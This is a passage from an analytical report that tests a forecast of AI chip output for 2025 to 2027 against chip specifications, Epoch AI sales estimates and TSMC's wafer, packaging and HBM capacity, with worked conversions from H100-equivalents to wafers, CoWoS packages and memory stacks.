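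Rubin's performance density is therefore about 2.0 on 16-bit numbers and 4.4 on 8-bit numbers, compared with the 2.5 that Dean assumed. His average for all chips made in 2027 is 2.4. On the 16-bit count, the average would be below 2.4 even if every chip were a Rubin, and his 25 million H100-sized dies would supply at most 50 million H100e. On the 8-bit count, the same dies would supply 60 million with Rubin on only 37 percent of the chip area and Blackwell on the rest (arithmetic).

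Total processing performance can't be used to choose between the 16-bit and 8-bit counts, because Rubin's is about 64,000 on 16-bit numbers and 140,000 on 8-bit numbers. Dean based his Rubin on a 16-bit figure, so the 16-bit count is the like-for-like test of his forecast. Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations because it believes major AI laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats to train and run models. The 8-bit count is probably closer to the useful computing a buyer gets. Both counts are worth carrying through the calculation, because if the forecast passes on one and fails on the other, the result depends on the unit at least as much as on factory capacity.

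In September 2026, Nvidia cut Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second without an announcement, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. This doesn't change the chip's H100e rating, which depends only on processing speed. The version of Rubin on Nvidia's eight-GPU server board also lost a little processing speed. The board is now listed at 130 petaflops on 8-bit numbers, which is 16.25 per chip, or 8.2 H100e, and has about 250 GB of memory per chip. To explain the memory figure, TechRadar suggests that Nvidia either used smaller stacks or disabled one of the eight. If it disabled one, each chip still uses eight stacks of supply.

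### Rubin Ultra in two versions

Nvidia planned a larger chip, Rubin Ultra, for 2027. As announced, it had four 800 mm² compute dies and 16 memory stacks holding one terabyte in total, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026), but that version may never ship. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* relays a SemiAnalysis report that Nvidia replaced it with a two-die, eight-stack version because of manufacturing difficulties.

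Nvidia has not confirmed that it cancelled Rubin Ultra, but Ohara (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相*, points out that the chip was missing from the roadmap Nvidia showed in June 2026. Ohara's unnamed sources blame the packaging. The interposer was to have 9.5 times the area of a reticle, but in the prototypes it warped and the wiring came away from the dies. A second attempt also failed.

Reports on Rubin Ultra's memory fit the smaller design. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, which draws on The Information, mentions test versions with 192 and 256 GB. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reports a change from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks. Eight stacks of eight layers hold 192 GB with 3 GB layers and 256 GB with 4 GB layers, so the two reports are consistent.

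If the reports are right, Rubin Ultra would have 64 DRAM layers. Rubin has 96, and the Rubin Ultra that Nvidia announced would have had 256 with the 16-layer stacks assumed in the table. This weakens the worry that memory needs per chip would outgrow Dean's allowance for manufacturing difficulty. The smaller version would also need less packaging for the same computing power. A CoWoS wafer would fit about five of the original packages, or 88 H100e on the 8-bit count, while 12 packages the size of Rubin's carry about 106 (arithmetic). Rubin is the safer chip to assume for 2027 because Rubin Ultra was due only in the second half of that year. SemiAnalysis also reports that the rack designed for Rubin Ultra has slipped to 2028, although Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was intact.

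### One million H100e, three ways

For example, one million H100e equals 400,000 B300s, each rated at 2.5 H100e. A logic wafer has room for the dies of 31 B300s. Die testing leaves enough good dies for 18.6, and packaging losses reduce that to 14.9, so 400,000 chips need 26,900 leading-edge wafers. A CoWoS wafer holds 17 packages, of which 13.6 are good, so the same chips need 29,400 CoWoS wafers. Each chip uses eight HBM stacks, so with a packaging yield of 80 percent, 400,000 chips need 4 million stacks.

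The H100 calculation starts from one million chips. Each wafer has room for 61 dies, packaging yield is 97 percent, and each chip uses five memory stacks. Matching one million H100s takes 250,000 Rubin chips when counted by 16-bit performance, or about 114,000 by 8-bit performance. All the results below are calculated from the parameters above.

| For one million H100e | H100 | B300 | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
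|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 250,000 | 114,000 |
| Leading-edge wafers | 28,200 | 26,900 | 16,800 | 7,600 |
| CoWoS wafers | 36,800 | 29,400 | 26,000 | 11,800 |
| HBM stacks | 5.2 million | 4.0 million | 2.5 million | 1.1 million |
| HBM, million GB | 82 | 144 | 90 | 41 |

The B300 needs only slightly fewer logic wafers than the H100 for the same computing power. It delivers 25 percent more computing power per unit of area, but its packaging fails more often and each failure destroys two large dies, which nearly cancels the gain. With a packaging yield of 95 percent, the B300 would need 22,600 wafers, a fifth fewer than the H100. Rubin uses the same area as the B300, so its saving comes from its density.

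Larger interposers reduce the number of packages per CoWoS wafer from 28 for the H100 to 17 for the B300 and 12 for Rubin, but packaging needs still fall because computing power per package rises faster. Before packaging losses, a wafer carries 28 H100e as H100s, 42.5 as B300s and 48 as Rubins on the 16-bit count. The gain from B300 to Rubin is small on this count because Rubin's separate input/output dies, which connect the chip to others, take up room on the interposer. The table assumes that these dies add 7 mm at each end. If they add 10 mm, only 10 packages fit on a wafer, and Rubin's need rises from 26,000 to 31,300 wafers, more than the B300's.

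Counting units is more misleading for memory than for wafers or packages. The B300 needs 23 percent fewer stacks than the H100 for the same computing power but 75 percent more gigabytes, because its stacks are taller and each DRAM layer holds more. According to Epoch AI, the B300 pushed up Nvidia's memory use in the second half of 2025. Rubin has the same 288 GB as the B300 but at least 1.6 times the computing power. Producing a given number of H100e in a year would therefore take far more memory if most of the chips were B300s than if most were Rubins.

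The assumed yield changes the results less than the choice of chip does, except for logic wafers. One million H100e of B300s need 40,300 leading-edge wafers at a die yield of 40 percent and 23,000 at 70 percent, the two ends of Epoch AI's range for the B200. The die yield doesn't affect the number of CoWoS wafers or memory stacks needed. Raising the packaging yield from 80 to 95 percent reduces all three quantities by about 16 percent.

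Counting memory stacks from the H100's 80 GB specification may miss one per package. The 80 GB is in five working stacks, but the package has six memory positions, and TechRadar notes that Nvidia disabled one stack. If the sixth position holds a real stack, the number of stacks needed rises from 5.2 million to 6.2 million.

### Mistakes that change the answer

Nvidia has at times counted each compute die as a GPU, which makes it easy to overcount parts by a factor of two or four. In 2025, it called its Rubin rack NVL144, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reported 3.6 exaflops for it. Nvidia now sells a rack with the same 3.6 exaflops under the name NVL72, because it has 72 packages of two dies each. Mistaking the 144 dies for packages, at eight memory stacks per package, gives 1,152 stacks per rack instead of 576.

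The announced Rubin Ultra rack was worse. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* lists "576 Rubin GPUs", which are dies in 144 packages. It also lists 2,304 memory chips, which is four per "GPU", although each package has 16. Dividing a rack's memory stacks by its stated number of GPUs is a quick way to catch the error. Dividing the rack's 5 exaflops on 8-bit numbers by 144 packages gives the table's 17.5 H100e per package.

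Mixing number formats can cause larger errors. The best-known figure for Rubin, 50 petaflops, is for 4-bit numbers and is sparse, meaning it assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros in the data. Dividing it by the H100's 1 petaflop on 16-bit numbers would make Rubin worth 50 H100e, and one million H100e would then take only 20,000 Rubins. Dividing Rubin's dense 4-bit speed of 35 petaflops by the H100's 8-bit speed gives about 18 H100e, which is still twice the correct rating. The two chips have to be compared using dense figures in the same format.

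Leaving out the yields makes the forecast look much easier to meet. For one million H100e of B300s, the formulas without yields give 12,900 leading-edge wafers instead of 26,900, 23,500 CoWoS wafers instead of 29,400, and 3.2 million memory stacks instead of 4 million. Adding the failure rate instead of dividing by the yield is a smaller error. When 20 percent of packages fail, production has to start with 25 percent more parts than it finishes, not 20 percent more.

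The logic formula also covers only compute dies, while a data centre needs other chips from advanced factories. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out server processors, network switches and network cards. NVIDIA's specifications give an idea of how many there are. A Rubin package contains 12 chips, which matches the two compute dies, eight memory stacks and two input/output dies described in 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. A full rack has 1,296 chips, or 18 for each of its 72 GPUs, so six chips per GPU are outside the package.

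Each GPU therefore comes with eight logic chips besides its two compute dies. If these chips averaged 100 mm², were all made on leading-edge wafers and had a 90 percent yield, they would add about 27 percent to the wafers needed for the compute dies (arithmetic). The actual addition depends on their sizes and processes. Some are probably made on older processes, but the main processor, Vera, is a large chip.

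The base dies of memory stacks also contain logic silicon, and memory makers have started to order these dies from chip foundries. According to Tom's Hardware, Micron has arranged for TSMC to make base dies for HBM4E, the generation after Rubin's HBM4, and customers can have them adapted. About 500 base dies measuring 11 by 11 mm fit on a wafer. If every base die for Rubin came from a leading-edge line with a 90 percent yield, the eight in each package would need a third as many wafers as its compute dies. This is an upper limit, because base dies made on an older process don't use leading-edge wafers.

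The base die of the memory stack may take over more functions from the main die. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth* describes a design for Nvidia's partners that moves the memory controller from the main die to the base die. Nvidia claims this leaves room for up to 30 percent more computing on the main die. Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, is the first partner. Rubin does not use the design, so it has little bearing on 2027, but in later chips, part of any gain in the compute dies' performance density would come from moving circuits to the memory.

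## Checking the method against chips already shipped

The forecast and the conversion can both be checked against chips shipped in 2024 and 2025. Comparing Dean's totals with sales shows whether his forecast was on course, and applying the formulas to the same chips shows whether they give realistic numbers of wafers and packages. Both checks rely on Epoch AI's estimates, because chip companies do not publish complete sales figures.

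### The stock at the end of 2025

Dean forecast a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million by then, but not all of them were running. About 16 million were running if data centres take one quarter to install a delivered chip, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported installation times of about three months in May 2025 and weeks by late 2025. The delay between sale and operation can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia can book a sale when a chip goes to a server maker, before any data centre receives it.

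For a test of factory capacity, 20 million is the right figure, because a chip waiting for installation has already used its wafers and memory. Epoch AI's count starts in 2022 and ignores retirements, while Dean's adds 2 million H100e from before 2023 and subtracts retired chips. Those retirements also total 2 million by the end of 2025, so his 18 million equals his figure for output from 2023 to 2025. The forecast was therefore about 10 percent too low.

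| Output, million H100e | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean (estimates for 2023 and 2024, forecast for 2025) | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Chip sales (arithmetic from Epoch AI's estimates) | 1.3 | 5.3 | about 13 |

The 2023 sales figure covers only Nvidia and Google. The 2024 comparison matters most because Dean's growth rates start from that year. The sales data show 3.3 million H100e for Nvidia and 2 million for everyone else, close to his figures of 3 million and 2 million. His starting level was about right, and most of his forecast's shortfall came from underestimating growth in 2025.

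Dean forecasts that the stock will grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year. An early Epoch AI fit to quarterly sales since 2022 gave a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in volume and sales grew about sixfold. Since 2024, the factor has been 2.5 a year. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations.

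Starting from 13 million H100e in 2025, output would reach about 140 million in 2027 if it grew 3.3 times a year, and about 80 million if it grew 2.5 times a year. Dean's 60 million is below both. The newer rate of 2.5 is the better comparison because the older one includes the 2023 surge, which started from a very small base.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Dean's next figure is 40 million H100e at the end of 2026. To get there from 20 million, companies would have to sell another 20 million during the year, about 1.5 times their 2025 sales. They were selling roughly 4 million a quarter at the end of 2025. If that rate grew 2.5 times over the year, 2026 sales would work out to about 29 million, bringing the total to 49 million by December. Even if chips took a quarter to install, about 39 million would be operating by then.

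The data published so far fit this path. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If that figure is the growth in total capacity sold from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, the world passed 40 million H100e by about the end of September 2026.

Output of Google's chips is rising quickly. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is twice the previous quarter's figure and 40 percent of the 5 million H100e a quarter that the forecast needs on average from all companies combined. Broadcom's statements suggest further growth. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter, up 221 percent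 from a year earlier, and guidance of $21.7 billion for the fourth. Those totals also include networking chips and other customers' processors.

Output in 2026 will therefore probably exceed Dean's forecast of 25 million H100e. He assumed that Rubin would supply about 31 percent of the year's chip area, but Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. At the B300's density of 1.25 H100e per H100-sized die, an output of 29 million H100e would take about 23 million such dies, while Dean forecast 16 million for 2026 and 25 million for 2027. Unless the newest TPUs are much denser than the B300, factories are reaching the forecast's total by using far more silicon, packaging and memory than it allowed for.

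TPUs are one case where faster chips did supply the growth in compute. In the third quarter of 2025, Google received about 780,000 TPUs, equivalent to 0.8 million H100s. A year later, Broadcom shipped about 800,000, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

### The authors' own grading

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compares 15 numerical predictions with what happened, 7 of them about computing power. It rates growth in computing power as mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest single training run. The project's best guess is that no leading company had made a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it calls its uncertainty extremely wide because companies disclose so little.

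Across all categories, they estimate that progress is at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The 15 predictions taken individually have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They prefer the 65 percent figure because the individual predictions give computing power so much weight, and most of their uncertainty is about what AI systems can do with a given amount of it. So the part of the scenario that depends on chip factories has held up better than the rest.

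The AI Futures Project also expects growth in training compute to slow. Together with slower growth in the number of human researchers, this delays its extrapolated date for the takeoff to superintelligence from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The grading does not revise Dean's production figures for 2026 and 2027. *Europe 2031* attributes a forecast of slower world growth to the group, based on work the group had not yet published.

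### How the sales estimates work

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from computing products. It splits that revenue among chip models using executives' comments to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025. At about $37,000 per chip, that works out to roughly 300,000 chips.

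Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million Blackwell dies, which is 3 million chips. Both figures exclude sales to China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, so its Blackwell count is about 15 percent too low.

The other companies disclose less. For Google, Epoch AI estimates TPU spending from Broadcom's revenue and divides it by a price estimated from production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it uses the company's own disclosure of Trainium2 volumes, and for Huawei it combines analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. Most of its 90 percent intervals run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

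Epoch AI's revisions also give a sense of the error. In January 2026, Epoch raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36 percent after experts commented on the production mix, and in March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million (*Changelog*). The first change added about 0.8 million H100e and the second removed about 0.7 million (arithmetic). Each was about 4 percent of the world total, and they nearly cancelled by chance. If the total is uncertain by 15 percent, the size of the Blackwell error, the true figure for the end of 2025 is between 17 and 23 million H100e, which includes Dean's 18 million.

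Older figures can also mislead. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the database's first release to 8 January 2026. That release gave a total of more than 15 million H100e, but its Nvidia data ran only to late October 2025, so the gap between that total and Dean's 18 million does not by itself show a shortfall.

### Why 2025 took 0.4 million wafers and not 0.2 million

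The simplest way to convert Dean's 2025 forecast to wafers is to divide his 9 million H100-sized dies by about 40 good dies per wafer, which gives 225,000 leading-edge wafers. The outside estimates imply nearly 400,000.

Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers from TSMC's revenue. It divides TSMC's reported revenue from each node by the wafer price, about $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm, then divides the total by TSMC's estimated 90 percent share of production. The result for 2025 is about 3.8 million wafers, of which Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 10 percent, or 383,000. SemiAnalysis' count of TSMC's 3 nm wafers is about 7 percent lower, and using it would reduce the world total by less than 3 percent.

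Epoch AI's pages differ on this share. The methodology page also calls AI a "single-digit-percent consumer" of these wafers, and the 12 percent from Epoch AI's second calculation covers an earlier period, from about September 2024 to August 2025. Supply in that period was 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, so 12 percent comes to between 384,000 and 420,000. Epoch AI also estimates that the four companies spent $7 billion on logic in 2025, which buys a similar number, 370,000 to 400,000 wafers, at its prices. Wafer counts are therefore a better basis for testing the method than shares.

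The table adds the likely causes of the gap one at a time. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Assumption (all rows except the last are arithmetic) | Leading-edge wafers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 9 million dies at 40 good dies per wafer | 225,000 |
| Die yield of 60% and packaging yield of 80% | 307,000 |
| 12.6 million H100e sold, not 11 million | 352,000 |
| Performance density of 1.15, not 1.22 | 373,000 |
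| Wafers for chips still in production at year end | 445,000 |
| Nvidia's unsold H20s and H200s | 483,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 383,000 |

Yield is the largest cause of the gap. Forty good dies per wafer implies a die yield of 65 percent and no losses in packaging. Using the B300 yields instead leaves 29 good dies per wafer and closes about half the gap.

The third row uses actual sales, without Huawei's chips. The fourth corrects the density to about 1.15 times the H100's, the average for Nvidia's chips sold in 2025. The average was this low because sales still included Hopper chips and the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to meet US export rules for China. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e but presumably uses as much silicon as an H100. The table applies Nvidia's density to all four designers, although the others' may differ.

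The next row covers the ten-week lag between wafer and sale, which meant that many wafers from late 2025 went into chips sold in 2026. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, this lag makes a year's wafer use about 19 percent higher than the amount needed for that year's sales (arithmetic).

Some chips used wafers but were not counted as sales. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s, an H100 with more memory, at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Together, these chips used about 38,000 leading-edge wafers.

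These causes overshoot the estimate by about a quarter, so some of the assumptions must be too pessimistic. The table applies Blackwell's packaging yield of 80 percent to every chip, although Google's, AMD's and Amazon's chips reach about 97 percent. Correcting that removes about 6 percent of the wafers. A die yield above 60 percent could account for the rest.

### A test on Nvidia and the correction factor

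Nvidia provides a cleaner test because its chips' sizes and sales are better documented. The 2024 and 2025 rows of the formulas both allow for the lag between production and sale. The 2024 row is more reliable because it needs only sales through March 2025, all of which are in the data. The 2025 row assumes that sales continued at October's rate through December, which gives about 3 million Blackwells and 1.3 million Hopper-generation chips for the year.

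| Nvidia's use of components | Leading-edge wafers | CoWoS wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, formulas (arithmetic) | 143,000 | 174,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI (outside estimate) | 135,000 | 187,000 |
| 2025, formulas (arithmetic) | 284,000 | 309,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI (outside estimate) | 283,000 | 377,000 |

For leading-edge wafers, the outside estimate is 0.94 times the formulas' result in 2024 and 1.00 times in 2025. For packaging, it is 1.07 times the formulas' result in 2024 and 1.22 times in 2025.

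The unsold chips explain most of the packaging difference in 2025. They would have taken about 50,000 CoWoS wafers, which raises the formulas' total to 359,000, within 5 percent of the outside estimate. Adding the same chips to the logic total would make it about 14 percent too high. The assumed die yield of 60 percent seems to be lower than the one behind the outside estimate, which roughly offsets the effect of leaving out the unsold chips. A yield of 68 percent, which is within Epoch AI's range for the B200, would bring the two logic totals into line with the unsold chips included.

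This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI calculates component use with the same formulas. It confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show TSMC's actual yields. The packaging figures have some outside support. JP Morgan put Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, close to both figures in the table, and AMD's in 2025 at 52,000, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. Its figure for Google is higher than Epoch AI's, at 96,000 compared with 81,000, possibly because it counts other companies' chips that Broadcom supplies.

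Memory is harder to check because the outside estimate is in dollars. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's HBM use in 2025 at $24.3 billion. The Blackwells, H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold needed about 1 billion gigabytes, including packaging losses, which works out to $10 to $20 billion at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Adding chips in production, unsold H200s and about $1.4 billion of HBM that Nvidia had bought in advance raises the range to $14 to $27 billion. Epoch's estimate falls within that range, but the range is too wide to give a separate correction for memory. Packaging is the best guide, because memory stacks are lost or left unsold along with the packages that contain them.

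For 2026 and 2027, this gives a simple correction:

- Leave the formulas' result for leading-edge wafers unchanged.
- Multiply the results for CoWoS wafers and HBM stacks by 1.15, the midpoint of the two years' packaging ratios, and try 1.07 and 1.22 as the low and high cases.
- Compare the results with factory output from about late October of the previous year to late October. With calendar-year output, add another 15 to 19 percent for the production lag while sales are growing 2.5 times a year.

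The correction applies only to the formulas with the yields given earlier. Assuming 40 good dies per wafer instead would require a factor of about 1.7 to match 2025. The high case may be too cautious for 2027, because much of the excess in 2025 came from export restrictions that left finished chips unsold. A new restriction or an abrupt change of chip generation could do the same again.

### How much of the supply the four designers already use

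The same estimates show that the four designers met their 2025 needs for HBM by buying a larger share of a growing market. Their share rose from about 66 percent in 2024 to 90 percent, according to Epoch AI. Their spending on HBM grew about 2.6 times, while the whole market roughly doubled, from $18 billion to $35 billion. All of the gain in share came from Nvidia, which went from 46 to 69 percent.

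Some of that memory had previously gone to China. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung exported about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US export controls on HBM took effect. The controls left more HBM for American designers. Those designers can't repeat that gain, because by the last quarter of 2025 they were already using about 97 percent of the world's HBM.

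The four designers used 98 to 99 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity around the start of 2025. Their share fell to between 83 and 86 percent later in the year as TSMC added lines. Because they already use most of the capacity, AI chip production can grow only slightly faster than CoWoS capacity.

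## Leading-edge wafers needed and TSMC's plans

Dean's forecast implies 16 million H100-sized dies in 2026 and 25 million in 2027. At his figure of 28 working dies per wafer, TSMC would have to process 571,000 leading-edge wafers for the 2026 chips and 893,000 for the 2027 chips.

The check against chips sold in 2024 and 2025 did not change the logic formula, which gives 29 working dies per wafer and slightly lower totals. That check allowed 15 to 19 percent for the ten-week lag between wafer and sale. About 10 percent is enough here, because Dean projects that chip area will grow by a factor of only about 1.6 a year.

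| Method (all arithmetic) | Wafers, 2026 | Per month | Wafers, 2027 | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's dies, 28 working dies per wafer | 571,000 | 48,000 | 893,000 | 74,000 |
| Dean's dies, 29 working dies per wafer | 546,000 | 46,000 | 854,000 | 71,000 |
| The same, plus 10% for the lag | 601,000 | 50,000 | 939,000 | 78,000 |
| Dean's dies, 40 per wafer, times 1.7 | 680,000 | 57,000 | 1,063,000 | 89,000 |

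The last row uses the factor of 1.7 needed to make the 40-die shortcut match 2025. That factor also covers chips stranded by export controls and sales above Dean's forecast, so the last row is a cautious upper figure. The third row is the central estimate used below.

### The same output as real chips

Unlike the area route, the product route separates 5 nm wafers from 3 nm wafers. Nvidia's B300 is in the 5 nm class and Rubin in the 3 nm class. Google's TPU v7 and its successor both use 3 nm, according to I/O Fund, an investment research site. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* adds Amazon's Trainium3 to the 3 nm group and reports that its wafers began entering the factory in early 2026, ahead of a large increase in output in the second half of the year.

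Google does not publish its die sizes, but a comparison with Rubin gives a rough number of TPUs per wafer. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites an estimate that the same batch of 3 nm wafers would make either 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million TPUs. With the yields used here, a wafer makes 14.9 finished Rubins, so it would make about 32 TPUs. I/O Fund cites the brokerage Wolfe's estimate that Google will ship about 3.3 million TPUs in 2026 and 5.1 million in 2027. Those would take about 103,000 and 160,000 wafers.

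| Mix of chips (arithmetic, before the lag) | 3 nm wafers | 5 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, 25 million H100e: all B300 | 0 | 673,000 |
| 2026, 25 million H100e: 3.3 million TPUs, the rest B300 | 103,000 | 468,000 |
| 2027, 60 million H100e: all Rubin, 16-bit count | 1,008,000 | 0 |
| 2027, 60 million H100e: 5.1 million TPUs, the rest Rubin, 8-bit count | 527,000 | 0 |
| 2027, 60 million H100e: half Rubin, half B300, 16-bit count | 504,000 | 807,000 |

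In the rows with TPUs, each TPU counts as 2.3 H100e, the figure for the TPU v7. Later TPUs are presumably faster, so those rows may overstate the number of wafers needed.

For 2026, the second row comes to 571,000 wafers, almost the same as the area route. For 2027, the number of wafers needed depends mostly on the number format. Rubin's large advantage on 8-bit numbers roughly halves the wafers needed for the same H100e. Compared with an all-Rubin year, a slow changeover from Blackwell halves the demand for 3 nm wafers but raises total wafer demand by 30 percent.

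### Inferring TSMC's output from its revenue

Epoch AI's method of dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by a wafer price also gives quarterly wafer counts. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 3 nm wafers brought in $8.01 billion. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 would give 364,000 to 471,000 wafers.

Epoch AI's published series ends in 2025. The 2026 rows below extend it by keeping the same prices and assuming that wafers account for 85 percent of TSMC's total revenue, the ratio implied by its figures for the last quarter of 2025. The 25 percent share for 3 nm in the first quarter of 2026 comes from an aggregator, AllInvestView's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Earnings Recaps* (2026). The later shares come from TSMC.

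| Quarter | 3 nm wafers, thousands | 5 nm wafers, thousands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q1 (outside estimate) | 72 | 347 | 419 |
| 2024 Q2 (outside estimate) | 139 | 370 | 509 |
| 2024 Q3 (outside estimate) | 201 | 363 | 564 |
| 2024 Q4 (outside estimate) | 300 | 453 | 753 |
| 2025 Q1 (outside estimate) | 244 | 442 | 686 |
| 2025 Q2 (outside estimate) | 302 | 533 | 835 |
| 2025 Q3 (outside estimate) | 332 | 617 | 949 |
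| 2025 Q4 (outside estimate) | 400 | 576 | 976 |
| 2026 Q1 (arithmetic) | 381 | – | – |
| 2026 Q2 (arithmetic) | 513 | 644 | 1,157 |
| 2026 Q3 (arithmetic) | 655 | 635 | 1,290 |

In 2025, TSMC made about 1.28 million 3 nm wafers and 2.17 million 5 nm wafers, or 3.45 million in total. The world total of 3.8 million used earlier includes other manufacturers, which the four big designers do not use for these accelerators, so TSMC's output is the better denominator. Dean counted 2.5 million wafers at TSMC for 2023, more than the 2.25 million that Epoch AI's method gives for 2024. His starting point for available wafers was therefore probably too high.

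The 2026 rows need more caution because they show 3 nm output rising 64 percent in three quarters, although TSMC opened no new 3 nm factory in that time. Converting 5 nm lines could explain some of the rise, but the 5 nm count does not fall. A more likely cause is that TSMC charges more than the assumed $20,000 per wafer. S&P Global (2026) notes that wafer prices in the second quarter were below expectations, but that does not rule out an increase. At $25,000 per wafer, the third-quarter count would be 524,000.

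Public estimates of TSMC's 3 nm capacity for 2026 and 2027 in wafers are scarce, so the supply cases start from the last quarter of 2025. The low case assumes TSMC keeps producing at that quarter's rate, which would give 1.6 million 3 nm wafers in 2026. The central case adds growth of 25 percent a year, a figure from TSMC's technology symposium, and reaches 1.84 million in 2026 and 2.3 million in 2027. The high case uses the revenue method without adjustment, including TSMC's revenue forecast for the fourth quarter, and gives 2.3 million in 2026. Dividing the same revenue by $25,000 per wafer instead of $20,000 gives the central figure of 1.84 million.

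### TSMC's guidance from October 2025 to October 2026

In October 2025, TSMC narrowed its planned capital spending for that year to between $40 billion and $42 billion, according to an automated summary from the brokerage platform Futu. Another automated summary, from VectorShift, says management put AI accelerator revenue growth slightly above its earlier figure, which was in the mid-40s percent a year. TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) attributes part of that quarter's higher profit margin to factories running closer to full capacity.

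TSMC gave the same reason in its next three earnings calls, beginning in January with the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Dean had cited reports of leading-edge lines running at 70 percent of capacity as evidence of slack, but TSMC's statements suggest that the slack was shrinking. In the January call, TSMC also budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026 and forecast that AI accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, according to the summary in MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

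Dean's forecast has chip area growing from 5.5 million dies in 2024 to 25 million in 2027. As a rough comparison, if TSMC's AI revenue grew 57 percent a year and the price per die stayed the same, TSMC would sell enough silicon for about 21 million dies in 2027. At the earlier rate of 45 percent, it would be 17 million, so the new guidance closed about half of the gap to the forecast within a few months. However, 3 nm wafers cost more than 5 nm ones, so revenue should grow faster than area, and the real shortfall would be larger. On the other hand, the growth rate is a five-year average, so growth through 2027 could be faster, which would make the shortfall smaller.

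By April, TSMC expected spending to be near the top of its range. Its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports revenue of $35.9 billion for the quarter, slightly above guidance.

TSMC showed capacity growth rates at its 2026 technology symposium. An analyst on the July call recalled them as 25 percent a year for 3 nm and 5 nm combined, from 2022 to 2027, and about 70 percent a year for 2 nm, from 2026 to 2028. When she asked whether those rates still held, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, answered, "Okay, now is bigger," but gave no new numbers.

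TSMC gave the fullest account of its plans in its July call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent for advanced processes. Wei attributed the increase to rising demand and higher equipment prices, so part of the extra money will not produce more wafers. He announced three new 3 nm factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and said that TSMC was still converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm in Taiwan and moving work between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines. When asked for a new AI growth rate, he gave no figure and said only that it was "stronger and stronger and stronger".

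One analyst suggested that demand for 3 nm and finer wafers was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could supply. Wei said that the company had no figure to share but that "the gap is very big". He expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then.

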